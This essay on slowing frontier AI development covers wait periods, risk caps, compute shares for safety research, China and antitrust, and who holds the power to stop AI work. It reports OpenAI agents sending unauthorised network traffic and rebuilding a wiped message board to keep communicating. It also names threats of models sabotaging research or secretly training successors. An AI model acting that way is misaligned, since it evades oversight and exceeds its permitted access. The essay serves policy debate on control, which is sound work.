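Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and the wait could grow, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks. Its share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors did not seem to see delays of this length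 as a serious threat.

Two weeks is probably long enough to run planned tests and look for obvious faults, but not to develop a missing method of oversight. Amodei wants evaluators to confirm that companies have taken adequate time to align their models. That could do more to enforce an order, but the evaluators would need a standard for adequate time.

The AI Futures Project regards a pause as a stopgap. Companies could continue making models cheaper to run and might prepare training data to use when the pause ended. A pause would make developers wait for alignment research only if the government tied the end of the pause to a research result.

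The rule on older models might allow only those trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. It would slow development most when models were improving quickly, and would delay when a model could sabotage research or secretly train its successor to share its aims. But after nine months, a model would become available for research even if nobody had learned how to oversee it.

A risk cap can hold a company back until its safeguards work. The AI Futures Project suggests that outside assessors with employee-level access estimate in advance each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, with a limit of perhaps 1% a month. Even at that limit, three companies running for 18 months would together have about a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe, if the risks were independent. The companies would also put pressure on the assessors, and a government could use the assessors' judgements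 to punish a company it disliked.

Even a well-run cap might not produce the missing research, because a company can meet it by keeping its present models weak or closely monitored. The AI Futures Project accepts that a cap may not give companies enough reason to do long-term alignment research. Gan's calculations also support doing a lot of safety research early if development is to stay under a cap later.

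### Can a regulator tell safety research from capability research?

Minimum shares of computing power would ensure that companies did some safety research. In the AI Futures Project's example, customers get at least 70% of a company's computing power and safety research gets 25%, which leaves at most 5% for capabilities. But a company could label capability work as safety work, and much research is both.

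The proposed solution is to make companies publish the code and results of nearly all the research in the safety share. A company that used that share for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would then mainly have to check that companies had published what they were required to.

Companies would be reluctant to use their most advanced methods in published experiments, so the safety research might fit their real systems poorly. The AI Futures Project would start with a share of about 5% and raise it only if the arrangement produced safety progress without too much capability progress. It still regards confidential research checked by auditors as a competitive alternative.

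### What about China and antitrust law?

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China in AI at four to eight months. It expects that if the United States halted development, China would take about a year to catch up, because Chinese companies rely partly on American algorithms and on the outputs of American models for training. If China came close to taking the lead, the United States could speed up again. It could therefore keep to the order through a short delay, but if the alignment research that had to come first took five years, it would have to abandon the order or reach an agreement with China.

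An international agreement could last for years or even decades, though the computing power left unused in the meantime would make its collapse more dangerous. Each side would also need to inspect the other. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to a precedent from 1987, when the American and Soviet governments agreed to open their missile sites to inspection by the other side. But computing power used for AI research may be harder to identify than a missile.

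American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they supply, and a court might treat an agreement between AI companies to slow development the same way. Amodei describes some forms of coordination as "legally challenging" without government support.

A company that slows down alone, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait, does not need an agreement with its competitors. A government rule that applied to every company would also remove the need for one. Such a rule would partly answer an objection from Karpf (2026), who asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Karpf notes that Amodei called for a slower race while Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

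### Who can stop the work?

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company has control over its AI only if particular people can detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, stop the system and reverse what was done. OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Authority to stop the agents would have been of little use before then. After OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using to communicate, the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting.

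As a first step, Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to publish who can stop a training run or a release, when that arrangement took effect, and whether anyone has used or tested it. They also want each company to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. A company could do this alone, without slowing down or revealing technical secrets. For alignment research, it could also name the person who decides whether a prerequisite has been met and record any warning that this person overruled.

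Publication would make a broken promise easier to see but would not prevent one. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose contracts that give an outsider the power to stop the work, followed by laws that make the arrangement permanent. They write that at most AI companies, outsiders can currently ask questions, issue warnings and publish their findings, but cannot stop anything.
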